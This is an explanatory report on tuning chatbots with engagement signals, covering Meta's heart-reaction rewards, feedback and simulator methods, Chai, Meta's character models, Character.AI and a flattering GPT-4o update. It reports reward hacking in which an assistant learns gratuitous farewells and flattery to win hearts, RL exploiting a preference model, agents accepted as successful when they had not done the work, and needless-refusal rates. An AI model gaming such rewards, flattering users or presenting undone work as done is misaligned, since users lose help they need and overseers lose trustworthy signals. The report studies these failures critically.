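The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. In all three, the training reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, each scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

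| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic person can send dozens.

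Meta describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the preference formula used for ordinary reward models, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the version with a heart weight of 0.3 means that annotators would choose the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Against the version with a weight of 0.1, they would choose the baseline's reply about 52% of the time. These averages could include a few much worse replies among many that hardly changed.

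Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies were about as long as before but more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The heart model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users in the live test gave more hearts to a warmer assistant, but this doesn't mean that they got better answers.

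### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

Users often give a heart reaction as they leave a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. Suppose someone gets good advice about a difficult landlord, thanks the assistant, and gives a heart only to its farewell. The farewell is labeled 1, and the messages containing the advice are labeled 0. Replies that end with a question have the opposite problem, because they invite another turn and so are seldom the last message, where users often give hearts.

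Choosing the best of four replies can amplify such a pattern quickly. If the assistant says "bye" in 0.72% of its replies, about 2.8% of sets of four will contain at least one goodbye. If the goodbye always won and the assistant copied the winners perfectly, it would say "bye" in 2.8% of its replies after one round, 11% after two and 37% after three. In practice, the drift penalty and the other objectives slowed the increase, and the version with the highest heart weight reached 2.8% only after thousands of training steps.

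That version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish twice, it wished them a fantastic day both times. In another example, the response to a greeting was to thank the user for a nice chat and sign off. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1, so it reported visible reward hacking only at 0.3, but the share of replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled even at 0.1.

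The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. At a weight of 0.3, the assistant wrote about 2,080 more replies containing "bye" per 100,000. If each was still twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. The rest must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. Removing the goodbyes would fix the most embarrassing result of the training but leave most of its effect in place.

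Han and colleagues tried several weights for the user signal and treated this kind of false friendliness as a limit on how high the weight could go. Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's role-play characters, later went further and decided against training directly on user-signal models.

### Refusals and missing hearts

Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so a proper refusal was usually labeled 0 in the data, just like a bad answer. The team tried to remove such cases with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety objective to correct the bias. This only partly worked, since unsafe replies on the safety tests still rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points in the two versions trained on hearts.

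Refusals are an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that most people who like a reply don't react to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction as the product of two things, liking the reply and bothering to react. If p is the probability that the user likes a reply and t is the probability that they bother to react, the probability that a user who stayed silent liked it is

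p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 80% of replies and give hearts to 0.1% of all replies, only ever to ones they like. They then like 79.98% of the replies without hearts, so a missing heart is almost no evidence of dislike. Cross-entropy training on hearts can still rank replies correctly if people who like a reply are equally likely to react in every kind of chat, but they react more often in some kinds than in others. Someone who gets a correct tax answer may copy it and leave, while someone who gets a sympathetic message after a breakup may well press the heart.

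Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate how likely the user is to like a reply and another for how likely they are to react. They use the two estimates to count each reply without a reaction as partly liked and partly disliked. Their proof that this removes the bias depends on that split being correct, which is hard to check because logged hearts show only how often users both liked a reply and reacted to it. They tested the method on public datasets with known judgments, hiding some of the positive ones, so its accuracy on real logs remains uncertain.

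### An invented example of the heart weight

Suppose a user has spent an hour preparing for an online job interview and writes, "Thanks, I think I'm ready." Earlier she pasted in the invitation, which gives the time in New York. She lives in Chicago and has the wrong hour in her diary. The assistant drafts four replies, and two reward models score each one from 0 to 10, one for helpfulness and the other for predicted hearts. The combined score is 0.7 times the helpfulness score plus the heart weight times the predicted hearts score. The numbers in this example are made up.

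| Candidate reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the wrong hour | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Offers one more practice question | 7 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Praises her and adds a general tip | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Wishes her luck, sends love and says bye | 6 | 9 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

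The assistant's choice changes where 5.6 + 2w = 4.2 + 9w, at a heart weight w of 0.2. Just below that weight, it tells her about the time, but just above it, it gives her a cheerful farewell and she misses the interview. A small change in the weight can therefore replace one reply with a completely different one, even though the average scores across all prompts change smoothly.

Meta gave each objective its own set of prompts instead of adding up scores for each reply in this way. It compared candidate replies to a heart prompt on predicted hearts, and candidate replies to a helpfulness prompt on helpfulness. If the interview message had been a heart prompt, the farewell would have won at any weight above zero. The weight determined how strongly the heart task affected the assistant compared with the other two tasks. Training on helpfulness could still limit the farewells, but only indirectly,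 because all three tasks were changing the same model.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. In the invented example, a minimum helpfulness score of 7 rules out the farewell, but the praise and the general tip now win, and she still has the wrong hour. The minimum would have to be 8 for her to be told that the hour is wrong.

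### Learning from what users write

Written complaints give a company more information than heart reactions do, but Liu and colleagues had mixed results with rewriting criticised answers. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results with a similar idea by training on the contrast between the old answer and the new one. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

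They first had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with ChatGPT. It labeled 26.5% of them as another attempt at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. The first category is broad. In one example, a user asked about the cultural meaning of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there would see it. The second question may show what the user cares about, but it could just as easily be a follow-up from someone happy with the first answer.

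#### Rewrites and personal histories

In the first of their two methods, a model sees its earlier reply and the user's follow-up, and writes an improved version. The rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻ form a pair for direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model during training. It maximises

log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Each fraction measures how much more likely the reply has become since the start of training, and σ is the function that an ordinary reward model uses to turn score differences into probabilities. The expression grows as the rewrite gains probability relative to the original. All these probabilities also depend on a short summary of the user's preferences, such as a liking for statistics or brief answers, which a language model writes from that user's other conversations.

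The second method covers requests that drew no complaint. The assistant writes 64 replies to each request, and an existing reward model scores them using the summary of the user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the pair. This method uses real requests and histories, but no user reactions to the 64 replies.

The team started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 model simulated each user and chose between the new replies and ChatGPT's original ones. For these results, every version had the summary of the user's preferences in its prompt.

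| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original replies |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 48.4% |
| Rewards conditioned on the user's history | 52.5% |

Rewriting achieved about two-thirds of its gain without using the complaints. Using them added 7.6 points, and conditioning the rewards on a user's history added 4.1. Ten people also compared replies, 50 turns each, and preferred the two trained assistants to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They were judging on behalf of strangers, so their preferences are better evidence of general improvement than of a better fit to individual users.

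Filtering made an even larger difference. Training on guided rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 points without it. The filter used a reward model to remove poor prompts and discard rewrites that scored below the original reply. That model was trained on other people's preferences, so those preferences strongly affected which user requests and complaints were used in training.

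The data also pairs users' complaints with replies those users never saw. The users had complained about ChatGPT's replies, but the researchers replaced these with replies written by Llama to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output. A complaint about a missing example may therefore be paired with a reply that contains one.

Jin and colleagues also report a rise in average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. That result came from simulated users, who pointed out the first wrong step in 10,000 flawed solutions to maths problems. The simulation took the location of each error from human annotations, whereas many people who ask for help with maths could not find that step themselves.

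#### Learning without a rewrite or a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the next message directly. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The method runs the same model again with the objection added to the prompt and looks at how the probability of each token in the old reply changes:

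Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

In this formula, x is the conversation, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is a token in the reply and y₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it. Training makes tokens with a negative value less likely and tokens with a positive value more likely. In this case, the words after "YES" become less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the values would usually be close to zero and training would barely change the model.

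Training on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The method depends on how accurately the model interprets the user's objection. It also cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to push the model into misbehaving, a limitation noted in the paper.

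Many follow-up messages don't show whether the user liked the assistant's reply. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to grade users' messages and trains a reward model on the grades. Its instructions allow the grader to base the grade for an unclear message, such as "Okay, next question", on the quality of the reply. That grade may be sensible, but it records the language model's opinion rather than one the user expressed.

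### Training against simulated users

Collecting feedback from real users is slow, and a company may not want to expose them to a half-trained assistant. The company can instead have a second language model play the user. The two models hold thousands of conversations, and the assistant learns from the scores it receives.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained user simulators at Google that also score the assistant's replies. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the reply, including a thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. WildChat doesn't record what users thought of the replies, so the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer about 239,000 assessments for the training data from what the users wrote next.

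A small assistant trained against one of these simulators satisfied 41.4% of the requirements on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests with a checklist for each, up from 28.8% before training. Training with scores from a separate judge model instead gave 41.1% and took more than twice as much computation. Training with ratings from an ordinary model told to act as a user gave 40.5%. Since the differences in quality were small, the main advantage of the new simulators was that they needed less computation. Another language model checked the replies against the lists, and no people tried the finished assistant.

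The simulator in that experiment produced only about 55% of the critiques real users had made at the same points in held-out conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.38 with people's ratings in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. By design, it also assesses only what an ordinary user can check at a glance, such as length or format. This is realistic, but it means the simulator can give full marks, as the shop owner's employee did, to a spreadsheet formula that silently omits December.

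#### Cooperative partners

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had 283 people use the trained assistants for writing tasks. When the assistant had been trained with a model simply told to act as a user, people preferred it to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which was no detectable difference. When the simulator had learned from real WildChat messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Judge models gave the rewards in both cases, so the difference came from how the simulated users behaved.

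The first assistant had learned to handle its training partner. Judges scored its conversations with that partner 88.5 out of 100, but its conversations with the simulator trained on real messages only 72.9. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5. Using a larger model to play the user did not produce a better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. Writing more fluent messages apparently does not make a model more like real users, who leave things out and change their minds.

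*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people who played the same role in 165 airline and retail tasks. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and it almost never wrote a short message. The service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulators trained to imitate people did not resemble the human customers any more closely, partly because they struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each task. Suh and colleagues' result may therefore not carry over from open-ended writing to customer service.

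#### Thanks for a failed attempt

Polite reactions can be mistaken for approval even when the simulated user is realistic. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small models work through 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge read only the request and the simulated user's reaction. An early version took messages such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for approval. A later version still accepted polite ways of giving up, which caused three of the five models that learned from it on a shopping task to collapse after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts correlated at −0.81 with the model's final performance.

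A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse even though the training examples remained clean, perhaps because there were too few examples.

The shoppers in that experiment knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also tried customer-service tasks in which the simulated customers could see only the conversation, not the database where the agent was supposed to make the change. The customers were sincerely grateful, and the judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures because the agent had not done the work they thanked it for.

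## Tuning companion and character chatbots for engagement

When a customer-service agent fails, a database will show it, even if the customer sincerely thanked the agent. No such record shows whether a chat with a companion or fictional character succeeded, so the companies that offer these chats mostly measure how long people talk and whether they return. Engagement is often the stated goal for these chatbots, whereas at Meta AI the reward for hearts had to compete with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

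### How Chai picked its replies

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made these characters more engaging. They started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model, a version of GPT-2, to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the highest-scoring one.

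Meta AI's team also picked the best of four replies, but it then trained the assistant on the replies it picked. Chai left its chatbot unchanged and discarded the weaker replies each time the chatbot answered. Chai's method has a limited effect, because picking from four replies makes any given reply at most four times as likely as before. It also requires generating four replies for every one sent.

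Chai derived the labels for its reward model automatically from 50 million partial conversations. In the main scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, a conversation with ten replies supplies eight engaging examples and two unengaging ones. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values brought no further improvement. Another scheme marked a reply as bad if the user asked for a new version of it, and a third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

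Such labels are easy to collect, but they count the last replies before every departure as unengaging, even when the user left for an unrelated reason, such as falling asleep. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and enough of them used all 70 in one conversation to cause a visible spike at that length. The last replies in those chats look unengaging only because the app cut the user off.

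The team measured success in two ways. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages that users send per conversation:

MCL = (1/|D|) Σ |C|

Here D is the set of conversations, and |C| is the number of exchanges in conversation C. The second measure, day-30 retention, is the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Chai Research called retention its "north star" and used conversation length as an approximation that was easier to measure.

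A few very long conversations would have dominated a plain average. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,000 conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The team therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average more stable but excludes the heaviest use. If a reward model lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 400, that conversation is no longer counted and the average can fall.

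### Longer chats did not always bring people back

Using a reward model to select replies lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without one. The two figures come from different tests, although Irvine and colleagues present the retention gain as a result of the longer conversations. The retention figure comes from a thirty-day experiment in which separate groups of about 10,000 new users talked to chatbots with different reward models.

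| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | 23.6% higher | 8.7% lower | 12.1% higher |
| The user won't ask for another version | 3.6% higher | 7.9% lower | 24.7% higher |
| Both | 16.8% higher | 8.2% lower | 30.3% higher |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that chose among these three models by conversation length alone would have picked the worst one for its main goal. A reply can draw one more message from a user, for example by breaking off at a cliffhanger, without giving them a reason to come back next week. Predicting regeneration may work better because it removes replies that annoy users enough to press the regenerate button.

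The percentages are relative to a retention rate that the team did not publish. If 10% of new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase brings the share to about 13%.

Star ratings were also more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones. About 84% of ratings gave the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Models that predicted ratings of at least two stars and at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively.

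Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added 5. Drafting 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by almost 14%, but the extra drafts cost money and can slow the app down. When the team added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter. A faster server can therefore lengthen conversations without any change in what the characters say.

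### Chai's later training

Chai soon went beyond choosing among drafts. According to a timeline from Chai Research, in May 2023 the company used reinforcement learning to change the chatbot itself so that sessions became less likely to end. It credits preference training in March 2024 with a 20% increase in engagement, and a newer reinforcement-learning method in March 2025 with another 15%. In November 2025 it began training larger models to increase revenue and screen time, and it reports that both rose by 25% when it deployed such models the next month. The timeline does not define engagement or describe the tests, so the size of these gains is much less certain than in the 2023 experiments.

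Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, says in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU* that thirty-day retention tests were too slow. The company now shows each new model to 5,000 users, who rate it, and gets a result in about three hours. This lets a research team of about five people test at least 100 models a week.

Beauchamp also describes how easily such ratings can mislead. Users find it funny when a character swears, so he says he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear. A thirty-day test might show that the joke wears off, but a three-hour test is too short to show this. Testing so quickly allows Chai to try hundreds of models, but also to find many more superficial ways to raise ratings.

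Beauchamp says a typical session lasts 90 minutes and includes about 150 messages, and he compares this with 70 minutes on TikTok. His evidence that users benefit comes from messages in which they say the characters helped them with depression or eating disorders. Those accounts may well be true, but conversation length and retention do not measure how often users benefit.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

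Meta has published a far more detailed account, in which Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested the first seven mainly inside the company. It opened the product to the public in July 2024 and released eight more versions by spring 2025. All the released versions had 70 billion parameters and started from Meta's Llama 3.1.

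Each round began with users' recent chats. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the samples had to be first exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no character could supply more than 3%.

Trained annotators then read these chats or talked to the characters, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The team discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that a reward model could not learn to prefer replies just because they were long or had many emoji.

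The team trained two preference models on the rankings. One scored replies individually and provided the reward for training, while the other compared two replies and served as a check. The team also trained user-signal models on real users' behaviour to predict, for instance, whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a complaint.

The team next used rejection sampling. As in Meta AI's training on hearts, it kept the best of several replies as a training example, but only if that reply's score passed a threshold. Some of the replies came from models with 405 billion parameters, which were too expensive to release. The team fine-tuned Llama on the selected replies and other data, used direct preference optimization to address urgent safety and style problems, and finished with reinforcement learning against the preference model. It then gave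 the new version to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the old one.

The team had to repeat all this for every version because the data went out of date quickly. As the characters change, users talk to them differently. A preference model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the winner in October's interactive chats only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on chats with the latest version produced 10.6% greater depth of engagement than training on chats with older versions.

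Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. The scoring model matched single annotators' labels about 59% of the time before training and at best 60% afterwards. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it improved from 67% to 71%.

#### Breadth and depth

Meta's two main measures capture how regularly people use the characters and how much they do when they use them. In a group of n users over seven days, they are

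breadth = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ/7)

depth = Σ Sᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of days on which user i was active, Sᵢ is that user's total activity during the week, such as the number of messages sent, and Aᵢ is 1 if the user was active at all and 0 otherwise. The reported gain, or lift, is 100 × (new version's figure ÷ old version's figure − 1).

Suppose a group has five users. In one week, the first chats on seven days and sends 140 messages, the second chats on three days and sends 30, the third chats on one day and sends 10, and the other two don't chat. Breadth is 11 active days out of a possible 35, or about 31%, and depth is 180 messages divided by three active users, or 60. If a better version leads a fourth user to send four messages on a single day, breadth rises by 9% but depth falls by 23%, although nobody has written less. If a worse version drives away the user who sent 10 messages,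 breadth falls by 9% and depth rises by 42%. A gain in depth is therefore good for the company only if breadth has not fallen.

#### Eight releases and one failure

Before each release, the team also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. It calculated separate rates for user traffic and internal testers' chats.

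| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

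Six of the eight versions gained in both breadth and depth, although Nie and colleagues say seven did. Seven versions gained on each measure, but version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 made statistically significant gains on both. If every change had lasted beyond its test week, the eight releases together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%.

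On user traffic, the preference model favoured Version 12's replies 70.7% of the time, which made it look like the best release yet. But with real users, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the characters towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. The 43.7% win rate on internal traffic was a warning, since an improvement that suited people in general should have appeared there too.

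After this failure, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that exact limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful releases. Version 14 came out after the team had set the limit. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failure more clearly, at 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But any threshold is a guess when there is only one failed release to learn from.

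### Four biases in users' reactions

In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues did not use these predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

Users often don't react to a helpful question early in a conversation, then press thumbs-up when they get the answer. Suppose someone asks a character to plan a birthday surprise, and the character first asks who it is for. The question improves the plan, but only the plan gets a thumbs-up. A model trained on such data learns to give long, immediate answers instead of asking clarifying questions.

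Like hearts, thumbs-up often come at the end of a chat, so a model trained on them also learns to favour farewells and flattery.

A third bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. As with hearts, a reward model can learn to predict reactions from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. This would do little harm if all the candidate replies belonged to the same kind of conversation, but a reply that turned an ordinary chat romantic could score higher just because romantic chats get a different mix of reactions.

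The last bias is mood carried over from earlier turns. A user who enjoyed the previous twenty messages may well like the next one even if it is mediocre, so the reward model learns to base its score on the user's earlier mood instead of the latest reply.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team used predictions of whether the user would continue or give a thumbs-up only as additional scores in rejection sampling. The signals still affect training, because the characters learn from examples chosen partly for their likelihood of keeping the user talking. But the effect is weaker than in reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score, whereas rejection sampling chooses among a few replies that existing models have already written. Engagement also shapes the product through A/B tests of breadth and depth, which are the main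 measure of each version's success.

### Pictures that users did not ask for

Meta also used pictures to increase engagement. From version 9, users could ask a character for an image, and from version 10, the model could send one unprompted when it predicted that a picture would enrich the conversation. To train this behavior, the team kept only examples where several annotators agreed on the timing and on whether the image generator's prompt reflected the whole conversation.

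The team credits requested images with a 1.7% gain in breadth and calls unrequested images the main cause of the further 2.1% gain in version 10. That version included other improvements, so the effect of the images alone is unknown. Unrequested images are still a clear example of a feature designed around engagement, because they are there to make the chat more absorbing rather than to serve a purpose the user already had.

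### Effects on tone, emoji and benchmarks

The characters became more cheerful, with a language-model judge classing 47% of the first version's replies as positive in sentiment and 63% of version 8's. Preachy replies fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6, and needless refusals on internal test prompts fell from about 20% in the first version to 15% in the last. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, a real improvement for users who had written a gruff detective and got a friendly assistant. The rise in positive replies is harder to assess, because the measure doesn't separate encouragement given to someone rehearsing a difficult conversation, who may welcome it, from encouragement given to someone describing a bad decision, which is unhelpful.

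Nie and colleagues report a spike in emoji in versions 11 and 12, which they say they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. However, their table shows no such spike. Emoji appear in about 16% of version 11's replies and 17% of version 12's, compared with 28% of the first version's.

Before running reinforcement learning, the team hid all emoji from the reward model so that it could neither reward nor punish them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 within 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. Correcting the reward model is therefore not enough to remove a habit already present in the prompts. The characters also overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and the team cut these repetitions by 60% by cleaning the fine-tuning data and the prompts.

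On standard tests, version 7, the one in use at launch, scored lower than Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

| Test | General-purpose Llama, 70 billion parameters | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

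By version 14, general knowledge had recovered to 84.5% and competition maths to 58.7%, but the score for short programs had dropped to 55.8%. Few people ask a role-play character to write code, so the loss matters little for this product. It would matter more in a general assistant trained the same way.

### What Meta did not measure

The paper lists well-being among the purposes of Meta's characters but reports no measure of it. The team published no survey on whether users were glad of the time they had spent, and no before-and-after comparison of their loneliness, sleep or contact with friends. Because Meta had already assigned users to versions at random for its A/B tests, a short questionnaire for both groups could have shown whether the version that increased depth by 19.4% also left people better off, worse off or about the same.

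An average also doesn't show which users account for the increase. If a tenth of users send half of all messages, a rise of about 39% among them alone would increase total messages by 19.4%. A small increase for everybody and a large one for the heaviest users could have very different consequences, but Nie and colleagues give no breakdown by earlier use, age or type of character. Seven days is too short to tell a lasting habit from curiosity about a new version.

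The safety reporting has a similar gap. The team describes automatic filters, human review and adversarial testing before each release. It publishes the rate of needless refusals for every version but not the rate of unsafe replies. Readers therefore can't tell whether the characters gave more unsafe replies as they became more willing to answer.

### Character.AI and Replika

Outsiders know much less about the methods behind two of the best-known companion products, Replika and Character.AI. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of both as opaque. Replika's methods remain largely unpublished, but Character.AI's announcements, business partners and users have revealed parts of its process.

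Character.AI's investor a16z (2023) praised companies that continually improve their models by feeding user engagement back into them. By August 2024, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2024), Character.AI was planning to rely more on other companies' language models and put more resources into post-training. This made its users' reactions more valuable, since competitors could start from the same base models but did not have its users.

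*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises a company blog post on how Character.AI adapted open models using fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, with feedback from its users. In tests, time on the platform rose by 22%, the number of sessions by 13%, and retention among lightly engaged users by 14%. Users also rated 60% more messages as positive, though some of that increase may only reflect the extra time they spent chatting, which gave them more messages to rate. The company then released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of users.

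Experiments on users also help decide which models Character.AI releases. *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation* is a customer story by Statsig, which supplies the company's testing software. In it, the data scientist Sri Lacoul calls online experiments the "tiebreaker" between models that have already gone through offline evaluation and adversarial testing. Character.AI tests nearly every change that users can see, and when the story was written it had run more than 500 experiments that year, including tests of ways to make money.

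Many users still protested in spring 2026, when Character.AI replaced several popular models with PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a feedback thread of about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. Users complained that the new model was melodramatic and that it narrated what characters did but seldom let them speak. The company had also added advertisements, usage limits, content filters and age checks around the same time, so some of the anger may have had little to do with the model. People who post on Reddit are also not typical users, and a model can do well on average in an A/B test while upsetting its most devoted users. The company may also have chosen the new models partly to save money, since 404 Media connects the wider changes to the high cost of running the service.

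In May, the company responded with an experimental version called PipSqueak 2 Yap, which had more dialogue and less narration. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the version was temporary, and that Character.AI planned to move its best elements into the main model after collecting feedback. The company had learned from written complaints that users wanted the characters to talk more, which it could not have learned from a fall in minutes or return visits.

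## Release tests, and how a flattering GPT-4o passed them

An A/B test measures only how versions of a product differ on whatever the company chose to count. It doesn't provide the kind of reasons Character.AI found in its users' written complaints. In April 2025, good A/B test results helped persuade OpenAI to release a flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

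### How a candidate reaches users

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness. The company often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one release candidate.

OpenAI first tested the candidate model offline, without any users, on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check", to catch problems that the automatic tests might miss. Safety tests mainly measured the direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, and a bad result could block the release. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. If the candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test.

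Each check has a different weakness. Offline tests can only find faults that somebody thought to test for. Expert testers can notice unexpected faults, but there are few of them, and their impressions are hard to weigh against metrics. An A/B test draws on thousands of ordinary conversations but reduces them to a few metrics.

### Choosing a winner is also optimisation

A company that repeatedly releases the candidate users return to most is optimising its assistant for return visits, even if it never trains on user signals. Candidates differ in ways nobody planned, because a change aimed at one behaviour usually alters others. The company builds the next candidates from the winner and tests again, so the traits that bring users back accumulate.

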